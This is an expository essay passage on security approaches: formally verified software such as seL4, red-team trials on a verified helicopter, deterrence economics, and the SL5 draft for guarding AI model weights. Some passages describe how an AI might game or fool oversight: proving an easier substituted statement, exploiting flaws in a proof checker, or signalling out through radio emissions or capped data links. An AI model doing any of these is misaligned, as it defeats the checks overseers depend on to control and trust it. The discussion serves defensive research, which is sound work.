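Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should. A specification states precisely what the program must do, and the proof shows step by step that the program itself, called the implementation, meets the specification. A computer checks every step.

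Take a program that compresses files. Its specification might be that, for every file d,

decompress(compress(d)) = d

so that nobody loses data by compressing it. Testers can try millions of files, but a proof covers every file at once, including the very rare ones that an attacker would search for. The theorems of Cohen and Turing don't prevent this, because engineers need a proof about only one program and can write it so that it is easy to reason about.

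Two functions that return the file unchanged would meet the specification in this example, even though they compress nothing. The developers of seL4, one of the best-known pieces of verified software, warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. An attacker who takes over the kernel has the whole machine. As *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* recounts, the developers specified what the kernel may do in the language of Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is a program that helps people write proofs and checks them. They implemented the kernel in about 10,000 lines of C, and proved that the code never does anything outside the specification:

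behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. According to the seL4 project, this rules out whole classes of common flaws. One is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, often giving an attacker a way to take control.

The developers then proved that a kernel with this behaviour is secure. On seL4, a program can use a piece of memory or a message channel only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies the resource and what the holder may do with it. Suppose component A may send messages to component B and has no other authority over it. The developers proved that A can never gain more authority than the access policy gives it, and that it can change nothing outside itself except B's message buffer and whether B is waiting or running. They also proved that, under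 stricter settings, no component can learn anything about another without permission, at least through the channels the proof covers.

The proof first reported in *seL4* had to assume that the compiler was correct, which left room for Thompson's attack. On some processors, automatic tools now prove that the compiled binary matches the C code. If a compiler inserted a back door, that proof would fail.

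Each of these results has the form "if assumptions A are true, the kernel has properties P." An adversary, however intelligent, cannot make P false while A is true, so it has to find an assumption that is false or make one false. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions, which include the correctness of about 340 lines of low-level ARM assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The hardware must work as its makers describe, and nobody can have tampered with it. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved, and Isabelle must have checked the proof correctly. The developers see the list as an advantage, because engineers can examine a few specific assumptions far more easily than many thousands of lines of code.

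### Attacking a verified helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried this approach on aircraft in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). As Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter that they could all work on. Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A red team of professional penetration testers attacked both aircraft at the start and after each phase.

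*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the red team broke into the original quadcopter easily in several ways and into the original helicopter within an hour. The team could have crashed the helicopter or flown it wherever they liked.

Boeing's engineers rebuilt the helicopter's software in three phases. They first moved the software on its mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that confines whatever runs inside it. In the second phase, they rewrote part of that software in Ivory, a language that prevents common memory errors, and added new checks on who was sending commands. In the third, they rewrote parts of the software that flies the aircraft. According to DARPA (2025), researchers replaced about 80,000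 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code.

Nobody proved the whole helicopter correct. The camera still ran on ordinary Linux, which the engineers expected to contain flaws, so they relied on seL4 to isolate it from everything else. An attacker in the camera's virtual machine could at most send false data to another program, which checked the data before using them.

In February 2017 the red team attacked the helicopter while it flew over hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard. The team had the source code and documentation, and the engineers had given them full control of the camera's virtual machine. They also used a virus on a USB stick. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation. Cofer and colleagues report that the red team found no exploitable flaw in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF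 CON conference to attack the quadcopter, and they failed too, according to Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers.

These trials count against Schneier's claim that penetration testers always succeed. The testers could read the code and attacked the same aircraft before and after the changes, so the result is good evidence that verified isolation works. It is weaker evidence about intelligence services, because the red team was far less capable than RAND's OC5 attackers and most of the accounts come from people who built or paid for the software. The proof covers attackers of any ability if its assumptions hold, and the trials were partly a search for assumptions the engineers had missed.

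The engineers left two attacks out of the guarantee. They decided not to limit what a legitimate user could order a military aircraft to do, so anyone who steals that user's identity can order it to crash. An attacker can also jam the radio, and the engineers could require only that the aircraft respond safely when it loses contact.

The helicopter's security depends on its settings as much as its code. A system of this size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one mistake in assigning them could give the camera access to the flight controls. seL4 would then correctly enforce the wrong policy. seL4's developers built a tool that generates the settings from the system's design and proves that the two match, but somebody still has to get the design right. The helicopter's trusted computing base therefore includes its settings and, in practice, the people who hold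 its credentials.

### Secrets that leak through timing

seL4's confidentiality proof has a larger gap. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. A spying program can fill the cache with its own data, let another program run, and then time how long it takes to read each item back. The slow items are the ones that the other program pushed out, so the spy learns which parts of memory that program used, and may be able to work out a secret key. The spy needs no forbidden access, because it reads only its own memory. *Time Protection* (2018) concludes that, after the seL4 proofs, keeping programs apart in memory could count as a solved problem, but that timing could not.

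In January 2018 researchers disclosed two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that exploited this kind of leak in most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces of the data it touched stay in the cache, where a spy can recover them by timing. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that employed much of the seL4 team, acknowledged in *Crisis* that Meltdown also affected seL4 and that the team was preparing a patch like the one for Linux. A technique then under development, which partitioned the hardware between groups of programs, would have helped against Spectre attacks from one program on another but not against Meltdown.

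Every step of the seL4 proof was correct, but the processors leaked information through timing, which the proof's model of the hardware left out. Although the developers had openly stated this exclusion, an engineer can't tell from a list of assumptions how badly an attacker can exploit each one.

The proposed repair, time protection, has the operating system clear or divide the shared parts of the processor whenever it switches between programs. Sison (2026) reported in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that the proof for seL4 was still in progress in September 2026. Some processors also hold exploitable traces that no operating system can clear, so a full solution needs different hardware.

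### Using proofs to control a superintelligence

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want to apply this method to AI systems far more intelligent than people. They argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that such a system, however intelligent, "can't do what's provably impossible".

Their proposal relies on proofs that can be very hard to find but easy to check. An untrusted AI writes a program, along with a proof that the program meets a specification people have approved. A simple checker examines the proof, and the computer runs the program only if the proof passes. People don't need to know the AI's goals, because even a hostile AI can get a program past the checker only if the program meets the specification. Computer scientists call such programs proof-carrying code.

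Tegmark and Omohundro want a worldwide standard under which powerful chips would run only proof-carrying code, and machines such as drones would act only when given a proof. In their example, terrorists use an AI to design a virus. The design program would not work without a proof that the virus was safe, and neither would the chips running it, the machine that makes the DNA or the drones meant to spread the virus. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the programs to be conventional code, because neural networks are too messy to verify. An AI would discover how to do a task and then turn its method into that kind of code.

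They divided the work into four tasks: discovering a method, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two the hard ones, and hoped that AI would soon do both. They put off the question of how to specify a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and proposed starting with easier targets.

Even security requirements that seem easy to specify are harder than they look. The two authors call it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But stolen credentials are still valid, as the designers of the helicopter recognised, so a thief could use them without violating that specification. As an example of poor security, the authors mention that for 15 years the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A proof that the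 lock opened only for the correct code would have been sound, but anyone who tried eight zeros could still have opened the lock.

### Proofs written by AI

Verified software is rare mainly because people have had to write the proofs by hand, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026). AI is beginning to change this, though unevenly. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* described a typical seL4 theorem that human experts had proved in three steps but language models failed to prove, even after several rounds of being shown the error messages. By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* was giving whole lemmas, the intermediate results of a proof, to Claude Code, a general coding agent with no special training in proof. The paper also covered programs that run several tasks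 at once and share memory, which earlier tests had mostly avoided.

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026), from the company Runtime Verification, describes a way to verify cryptographic code already in production. The pipeline translates the code into Lean, a proof assistant. Existing libraries supply the specifications, and two AI provers complete the proofs. The proofs apply to the original code only if the translation is correct, so the translator is part of the trusted computing base.

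The most informative test is of lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. Their main theorem is that, for data under a gigabyte, decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher had another AI agent attack the program, after removing the proofs so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory flaw in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One could crash the part that reads archive files, which had not been verified. The other was a memory flaw in the Lean runtime, the software that Lean programs need in order to run. Years earlier, testers of CompCert, a verified compiler, had similarly found bugs in its unverified front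 end but none in its verified optimisation stages.

A language model may also replace the statement it was asked to prove with an easier one that isn't equivalent, as Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*. The checker will accept the proof, so a person has to read the statement that was actually proved.

In July 2026 a researcher published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. The disproof, produced with AI help, exploited a flaw in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, and the kernel accepted it. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that a second, independently written checker also accepted it, and that the same flaw allowed a "proof" that 0 = 1. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report, as skybrian noted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A few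 days earlier they had fixed another flaw, which a user had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean (2026) notes that exploiting this earlier flaw required hostile code running in the same process as the checker, and that the recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs was not vulnerable.

Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no intelligence can prove a falsehood, but an AI may be able to make a faulty proof checker accept one. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects more such cases because AI systems are good at finding flaws in checkers. The defender is still much better off than Anderson's Brian, who faced a million flaws. A checker is small enough that developers may eventually find and fix all its flaws. A developer who relied on a checker to contain a superintelligence would need them all fixed before the superintelligence started looking for them.

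### Proofs about the physical world

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the dangers people worry about are physical. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in its landing computer, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail. He cites an estimate that software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

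Dickson then considers a machine that makes DNA. To prove that it will never make anything harmful, engineers would need a model that predicts how any sequence could affect a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need to start from accurate data about a real body. A team at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to record the structure of one cubic millimetre of brain, about a millionth of the whole organ. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares demanding such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He favours verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

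Dickson also objects that, even if biology were fully understood, a buyer who receives a DNA machine and a proof could not easily tell whether the proof describes that particular machine. A proof about the original design would not reveal an implant added in transit. He accepts that AI will help write proofs, but doubts that it will supply the models and measurements before the dangers arrive.

Omohundro has replied that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers don't need to verify every possible machine because they can design ones that are provably safe. For the DNA machine, the second point is stronger than Dickson allows. Designers don't need a theory of harm to build a machine that makes only sequences on an approved list. It would not make a new virus, but it also would not make a new medicine until somebody approved it. People would still have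 to draw up the list correctly and make sure nobody had altered the machine.

The same approach does not work for an AI that talks to people. A developer could restrict it to a list of approved answers, but it would be of little use. Whether an answer misleads depends on who reads it and what they already believe, and even a genuine photograph can mislead in the wrong context.

### From memory protection to human extinction

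The table runs from properties that engineers have proved for working software to some that nobody knows how to specify.

| Property | State of the proof |
|---|---|
| Programs on one computer cannot alter each other's memory without permission | Complete for seL4 on some processors and settings |
| Compiled code does what the source code means | Complete for the main stages of the CompCert compiler |
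| A file system recovers correctly after a crash | Complete for FSCQ, a research system |
| A program cannot learn another's secrets from timing | In progress for seL4; depends on the hardware |
| An aircraft obeys only authorised commands | Proofs of some parts of the HACMS aircraft; no single theorem for the whole |
| A DNA machine makes nothing harmful | No adequate specification, except for a fixed list of approved sequences |
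| An AI never misleads anyone, or never drives humanity extinct | No known specification |

The properties that AI developers would most like proved are near the middle of the table. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. Provably preventing specific dangerous actions, such as sending data out without permission, ranked ninth in importance and was listed as work still to do.

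Part of that goal is easy to specify. Suppose a model's weights fill a terabyte, and engineers prove that the only link out of the building carries at most one megabyte a day. Stealing the weights over that link would take anyone, including the AI itself, about 2,700 years. But nobody knows how to specify the requirement that nothing in the daily megabyte could persuade an employee to carry the weights out on a disk.

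## The view that security rests on deterrence

On the deterrence view, most security works by making people expect to be caught and punished. An employee who could carry a disk of model weights out of the building usually leaves it where it is because she expects that her employer would find out and that she would lose her job and perhaps go to prison.

### Value, locks and punishment

Lampson sets a modest goal, that computers should be as secure as things in the real world and that people should believe they are. Houses and shops fall well short of perfect security, and forging a credit card takes little technology. Lampson argues that people live with this because real-world security depends on value, locks and punishment. An intruder weighs the value of what he could take against the risk of punishment. Locks keep out casual intruders by making a break-in harder, but don't provide absolute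 security. Punishment contributes most to security, because the police catch enough burglars to make a life of crime unattractive.

Repeated crime is easier to deter than a single crime. Lampson says a forged card is quite safe to use at least a few times. If each use carries an independent 2 per cent chance of arrest, the chance of avoiding arrest is 96 per cent after two uses but only 36 per cent after fifty.

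Lampson thinks perfect defences cost too much. Secure systems are complicated, and security gets in the way of other things people want. Programmers who have to get everything right take longer and deliver fewer features. Users and administrators take shortcuts, and Lampson mentions a large company in which more than half the database servers had a blank administrator password. He thinks people forget that perfect security is too expensive for computers because software is cheap to copy, never wears out, and can't be attacked with a drill, so it is easy to imagine that it could be nearly perfect.

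He also infers that poor security wasn't hurting buyers much, because they complained about it but would accept little expense or inconvenience to improve it. This inference holds only for losses that fall on the buyer. A criminal who takes over a home computer to send spam may bother millions of other people without noticeably harming the owner, who then has little reason to pay for better security.

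Lampson concludes that the police contribute more to security than locks do, and he would put detection, recovery and punishment ahead of prevention. A computer therefore needs to identify who makes each request and record what it allowed. He considers an undetected attack much more dangerous than a detected one, because the attacker can repeat it and the victim doesn't know to change his plans or call the police.

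In the conference slides *Perspectives on Security*, Lampson (2015) calls this approach retroactive security and recommends concentrating on things that have happened instead of the many more that might. By then he thought forty years of experience had shown that access control, the rules about who may open or change what, doesn't work. It blocks access, which stops people from doing their work, so they relax the rules, usually too much, and nobody notices until there is a disaster. He points out that the financial system relies more on being able to undo transactions than on vaults.

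The same slides list intrusion detection among the ideas that had failed to gain wide adoption. This is awkward for Lampson, because an attack has to be noticed before anyone can be punished for it. He also gives no figures to show that police prevent more break-ins than locks do. Burglars have to turn up in person, whereas he himself warns that anyone on the internet can attack from anywhere.

### Intruders who count the cost

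At a conference at the Georgia Institute of Technology in October 1977, Gaines and Shapiro suggested looking at security from the point of view of the potential intruder. He wants to read some information, or change information that somebody else will use, because he expects to gain from it. He may give up if he thinks this would take too much time, effort or money, and strong protection and cryptography increase all three. He also risks detection, which could bring social stigma as well as legal penalties. Gaines and Shapiro thought this risk could deter him substantially even if he had no idea how large it was.

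They had practical reasons to look beyond protection. Programmers had tried to repair the operating systems of the day, but many flaws remained. Since those flaws were easy to exploit, fixing only a few brought little benefit.

Yet computers in 1977 did very little to detect intruders. Some systems told users at each login when they had last logged in, so that they could spot logins that weren't theirs, but users soon stopped reading the message. Gaines and Shapiro proposed recording every time someone other than a file's owner opened it. To stop an intruder from erasing the record, the computer could write it to a tape drive that could not go backwards.

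Schneier's book *Liars and Outliers* (2012) extends the argument to people who never consider an attack. It describes four pressures that keep most people honest: morals, reputation, laws and other formal rules, and security systems such as locks and alarms. A shop assistant alone with the till may leave the money there because she thinks stealing is wrong, because her colleagues would despise her, because she could be prosecuted, or because the till records every sale. Morals and reputation work best in small groups where people know one another, while larger societies also need laws and security systems. Schneier expects some people to cheat under any arrangement, and thinks trying to stop them all would not be worthwhile.

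If Schneier is right, Lampson credits the police with some honesty that comes from conscience and reputation. Those pressures may be weaker online. An attacker never has to meet his victims, his friends may admire him for the attack, and if he is a spy, he may even consider it his duty.

### When an attack pays

The economist Gary Becker put the criminal's choice into mathematical form in 1968. The laptop thief's calculation is a simple version of his model, in which an attack pays when

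p × V > C + q × F

where p and q are again the chances of success and punishment, V is the gain, C the cost and F the penalty.

Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of gaining $10,000, the attack costs him $1,000, and he would pay $200,000 to avoid the penalty. Without any risk of punishment, he expects to make $5,000 − $1,000 = $4,000. A 2 per cent chance of punishment costs him 0.02 × $200,000 = $4,000 on average, which removes the profit. The break-even chance of punishment is

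q = (p × V − C) ÷ F

and any higher chance makes the attack a losing bet.

| Chance of success | Chance of punishment | Penalty | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | $200,000 | $4,000 |
| 50% | 2% | $200,000 | $0 |
| 50% | 3% | $200,000 | −$2,000 |
| 50% | 1% | $400,000 | $0 |
| 30% | 1% | $200,000 | $0 |

In the last row, a defence that still fails three times in ten removes the attacker's profit with only half the chance of punishment. Locks and police can partly replace each other, so a poor lock may be good enough in a well-policed town.

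The formula doesn't include the victim's loss. A vandal may destroy records worth a million dollars for an evening's amusement, and a fairly small expected penalty could deter him.

### Certainty and severity

In the table, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment. If this held in practice, a government could save money by employing fewer police officers and imposing longer sentences, but research on crime suggests that this would not work.

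In *Deterrence* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence for an audience of economists. Studies consistently found that police presence deterred crime, whether it changed through hiring or deployment, but that lengthening already long prison sentences had a modest effect at most. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of another of his 2013 reviews by the US Justice Department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, states that the chance of being caught deters crime far more effectively than even draconian punishment. This is partly because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes, and the sight of a police officer is more likely to influence them than a new law, according to the summary.

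A review published by the American research company NSI (2024) also ranks likelihood first, followed by speed and then severity. Speed is harder to fit into the formula, because an offender gains by putting off a fine but may want to get a prison sentence over with.

Certainty may matter more than severity because arrest itself punishes an offender, who can lose his job and the respect of his family whatever sentence he receives. Suppose that the arrest is equivalent to a $150,000 fine and the sentence to a $50,000 fine, and that he faces a 1 per cent chance of both. His expected penalty is $2,000. Doubling the chance of arrest raises it to $4,000, but doubling the sentence raises it to only $2,500.

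The evidence for deterrence is about the chance of being caught. NIJ reports no evidence that deterrence increases when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely. This distinction matters online, where investigators may identify a hacker years before anyone can arrest him, if anyone ever can. An indictment may keep him from travelling abroad, but he can still live freely at home.

Most of this research concerns ordinary crime, so while it supports the claim that certainty matters more than severity, it is weaker evidence that police deter hackers. It also describes offenders on average. According to NIJ, between 2 and 5 per cent of offenders commit half or more of all crimes, and nobody can reliably identify them in advance. A policy that deters most offenders may have little effect on the most persistent ones.

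### Why most careless people escape harm

Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft ask why criminals don't rob everyone who ignores security advice. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), they cite a survey in which 90 per cent of users shared passwords across accounts and 14 per cent had never changed their banking password. Yet estimates put the proportion of users who had an account hijacked each year below 5 per cent. If everyone's security were only as good as its weakest point, that figure should have been much higher.

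Part of the answer is that there are not enough attackers. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that even two million criminals would be outnumbered a thousand to one by two billion internet users. Most users therefore face only criminals who send the same attack to huge numbers of people and need to make a profit overall, rather than an attacker who studies them individually and keeps trying until he gets in.

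Florêncio and Herley write that profit as

profit = (1 − b) × (p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₙVₙ) − C

where b is the chance that a bank or other service blocks the fraud, pᵢ is the chance that the attack works on user i, Vᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that user, and C is the cost of attacking all n users.

One of their examples is a criminal who guesses that a million people use their dog's name as a password. One per cent of them do, and he can find the name online for 1 per cent of those, which gives him 100 accounts. Each is worth $500, but the banks block nine thefts in ten, so he makes $5,000. If looking up each person costs him 10 cents, he spends $100,000 and loses $95,000. Each of the 100 vulnerable people would have been an excellent target, with an expected gain of $50 for 10 cents of research, but he could not identify them without looking up everybody.

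Everyone who chose a different password protects the careless users in this example by making the attack unprofitable. Florêncio and Herley call this a sum-of-efforts defence. How common a bad habit is therefore matters at least as much as how bad it is. Using a dog's name as a password becomes more dangerous as more people do it.

An attacker would do better if he could identify profitable victims beforehand. Herley considers an attacker who can profit from only one person in 10,000 and needs one attack in 20 to succeed. This attacker must find a trait about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. Even after decades of research, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. An attacker with an equally accurate test would succeed about once in 690 attempts.

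A thief who gets into an account may still be unable to get money out of it. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, explain that banks can reverse most transfers made with a stolen password. Thieves therefore recruit people known as mules, who receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that cannot be reversed. When the bank takes back the original transfer, the mule loses the money. A thief can use each mule only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits theft more than the supply of passwords does. Herley reports that stolen credentials sold for a fraction of a penny per dollar in the account. He also reports that a network of hijacked computers sending a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

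This account supports only part of Lampson's argument. The criminals weigh costs against gains, but Florêncio and Herley's formula has no term for punishment. It explains why most people would escape harm even if the police never caught anyone. The bank's power to reverse a payment plays a larger part than punishment, as Lampson's remarks about finance suggest.

The account also depends on costs that can change. Herley mentioned ransomware as a possible way to make money from hijacked computers, though mainly from people without good backups. Ransomware gangs now often demand payment in bitcoin, which no bank can reverse, so they don't need mules. And if software cut the cost of researching each person from 10 cents to a tenth of a cent, the criminal looking for dogs' names would spend $1,000 and make a $4,000 profit instead of a loss, even though users were no more careless than before.

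Some targets stand out too much to be protected by the number of other potential victims. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who puts effort into each victim needs value that is both visible and concentrated in a few people. An AI company whose weights cost $78 million to train fits that description closely. Florêncio and Herley also exclude from their analysis attackers who want revenge or fame, or who have one particular victim in mind. They agree that a person's weakest point determines whether such an attacker succeeds.

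### What punishment requires

The chance of punishment, q, is the result of several steps. Somebody has to notice the attack, establish who did it (attribution), and be able to reach that person. If the victim notices half of all attacks, investigators identify the attacker in 40 per cent of those cases, and police can arrest 10 per cent of the people identified, then

q = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2%

which is just enough to remove the $4,000 profit in the earlier example. Now suppose the attacker moves to a country that almost never hands over its citizens, and the chance of arrest after identification falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. His expected penalty drops to $400. To restore the original deterrent, the penalty would have to rise from $200,000 to $2 million, and the evidence on severity suggests that he might not pay much attention to the increase.

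Attribution has to be accurate as well as frequent. If w is the chance that someone who didn't attack is punished anyway, attacking adds only q − w to the risk, so an attack pays when

p × V − C > (q − w) × F

With q at 2 per cent and w at 1 per cent, holding back saves the attacker an expected $2,000 in penalties but costs him $4,000 in profit. A government that punishes the same suspects after every attack therefore gives them less reason to refrain from attacking.

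Deterrence also requires an attacker with something to lose. Courts can't collect a million dollars from someone who has a hundred, and the threat of prison does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack. The attacker must also know about the penalty and believe that he will avoid it by holding back, because a penalty he expects either way gives him no reason to stop.

Employees generally meet these conditions better than strangers do. Their employer knows who they are and where they live, can record which files they open, and pays their salaries. This is a good argument for keeping logs inside a company, even though they may do little to deter a criminal abroad. The conditions are much harder to meet for states, which have no police above them, and for AI systems, which may have nothing that people know how to take away.

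### When one failure is too many

Deterrence reduces the number of attacks, but it rarely eliminates them. Suppose 1,000 people are willing and able to steal from a shop once a year, and fear of arrest stops 99 per cent of them. The shop suffers ten thefts a year instead of 1,000, and its owner can cover the loss by raising prices. If the same 1,000 people could steal a file of model weights, the ten who were not deterred might still take it. A thief who succeeded could pass copies to anyone, and arresting him would not recover them.

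A shopkeeper can also count his losses and hire another guard if there are too many, but the owner of a single irreplaceable secret may have no clear evidence that the deterrent doesn't work until the secret is stolen. Years without a theft may mean that the deterrent works, or only that nobody capable has tried yet.

Lampson recognizes that his argument changes for national security, where avoiding mistakes matters more because the stakes are higher and no police or courts can intervene. Either condition can occur without the other. A laboratory in a well-policed country may hold a virus that could kill millions. Its staff have every reason to fear arrest, but the public can't rely on arresting a thief after the virus has escaped.

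A larger loss to the victim doesn't by itself make an attacker harder to deter. If he stands to gain $10,000, a 5 per cent chance of a $200,000 penalty removes his expected profit whether the victim loses $10,000 or $10 billion. But the remaining risk matters more when the loss is larger. If the chance of theft is one in a thousand each year, the expected annual loss is $10 for the first victim and $10 million for the second, who should be willing to spend far more on prevention even though both face the same thief. Lampson's measure of risk multiplies the probability of a loss by the cost of recovering from it, so it doesn't work if the loss would be permanent and affect everyone.

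A very valuable prize makes deterrence harder. If V is $100 million and the other figures stay the same, the attacker expects to make nearly $50 million. Even certain punishment would cost him only $200,000. With a 2 per cent chance of punishment, the penalty would have to be as bad for him as losing about $2.5 billion, which is more than any court can impose on most people. Herley describes the extreme case, in which the prize is infinitely valuable or attacks cost nothing. The limits on criminals then disappear, and the defender can't neglect any defence. He thinks neither condition is literally true of crime for money, but an adversary willing to spend almost any amount to get one particular secret comes close.

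For an asset of this kind, fear of punishment is still useful against employees and ordinary criminals. Against everyone else, the owner has to make success unlikely and expensive, or arrange the system so that one break-in doesn't expose everything.

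## The view that systems should be built to survive a break-in

Engineers who hold the fourth view assume that some defence in a computer system will fail, without knowing which, so they try to make the attack slow, easy to notice, limited in what it can reach, and possible to recover from. Banks plan for robberies in the same way. A bank keeps little cash in each till and puts the rest in a safe with a time lock, so a robber has to wait for anything worth taking while a silent alarm alerts the police. Insurance covers whatever he steals.

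They can accept Schneier's claim that penetration testers always get in, because a thief who gets in still has to find what he came for and carry it out. The defender keeps it if

time to steal > time to notice + time to respond

Thicker walls raise the left side, and better alarms or closer guards lower the right. In the SL5 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues borrow a rule of this kind from US government secure rooms. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is in the open, and within 15 if it is locked in an approved container. The container only has to delay an intruder for the extra ten minutes, not keep them out indefinitely.

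### An attack on an SL5 laboratory

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, which brings together AI companies, data centre operators, chip makers and national security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Its assumed attacker is what RAND calls an OC5 operation, with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues are thinking mainly of an AI company that is close to automating its own research. They expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could keep that model off the internet and still get most of the benefit.

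This first version, from March 2026, concentrates on work that takes years. The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and nobody can rebuild a data centre or redesign a chip in that time.

Suppose an intelligence service wants the model's weights. It can't reach them from the internet, because the company's SL5 network is air-gapped. The network may cover several sites, including city offices, but every machine on it is inside a sealed, shielded enclosure where wireless devices are forbidden. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following an authorised person in.

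The service could tap the cable between two sites, but it would then have to defeat two encryption devices in a row, which the company must buy from different suppliers. If each device has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw the service can exploit, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both do is 1 per cent. Two devices from one supplier would probably share their flaws, and the chance would stay near 10 per cent. The chance could also exceed 1 per cent if the two suppliers bought the same cryptographic chip. Adding the second device makes outages more likely, because each device cuts the link if it fails, and Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to add spares.

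If the service gets onto the network, it still doesn't have the weights. The company keeps them in weight enclaves, smaller isolated networks that hold the model and the systems that need direct access to it. An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. The model can design research experiments, but the company runs them on confined machines outside the enclave. Metal racks cut the enclave's radio emissions to a ten-billionth of their power, partly because an advanced model might learn to use those emissions to send signals.

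Data reach the AI chips in the enclave in encrypted form, and each chip decrypts them only after blocking the host computer from the chip's memory, so an intruder who controls the host sees scrambled data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current commercial chips fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the isolation depends on the host's processor. Chip makers also leave physical attacks out of their threat models. An intruder might also get data out by combining several approved operations that are harmless individually, and current chips have no protection against that.

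Recruiting employees may be easier. The draft requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights and two to be present at all times in the protected areas, so the service needs two accomplices. If 40 employees have clearance and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of accepting a bribe, the chance that at least two would accept is about 60 per cent. With five such employees, it is about 2 per cent. The two-person rule therefore protects much better when few people are eligible, and rotating the pairs makes it harder for two accomplices to be on duty together.

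The service may also have tampered with the hardware years earlier. The draft asks companies to keep an inventory of suppliers, impose the same security requirements on the suppliers' own suppliers, inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests, and test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. These checks matter because someone who alters a chip during manufacture can install a back door that bypasses the chip's other protections. They are also hard to carry out. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI (2025), reports that American data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components, and that moving production home would take years.

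### How long the theft would take

If all these defences fail, the thief still has to send the weights out. The draft requires hardware that caps how much data can leave an enclave each second. Thiergart and colleagues let each company choose the rate based on its model's size and how long it wants to delay a thief. The table gives the time needed to send out a one-terabyte model (10¹² bytes) at two possible rates.

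| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 megabyte a second | At 10 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 terabyte | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| The weights, compressed to a quarter of their size | 250 gigabytes | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| A ten-page description of a training method | 30 kilobytes | 0.03 seconds | 3 seconds |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.03 milliseconds | 3 milliseconds |

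The cap applies to each enclave separately, so a thief with access to three enclaves that hold the same model could send a third of it from each and, at the slower rate, finish in about a year.

A slow theft gives the defenders more chances to notice. Suppose monitoring has an independent 1 per cent chance of catching the leak each day. The thief has an 89 per cent chance of going unnoticed for 12 days, but over 3.2 years his chance is

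0.99¹¹⁵⁷ ≈ 1 in 110,000

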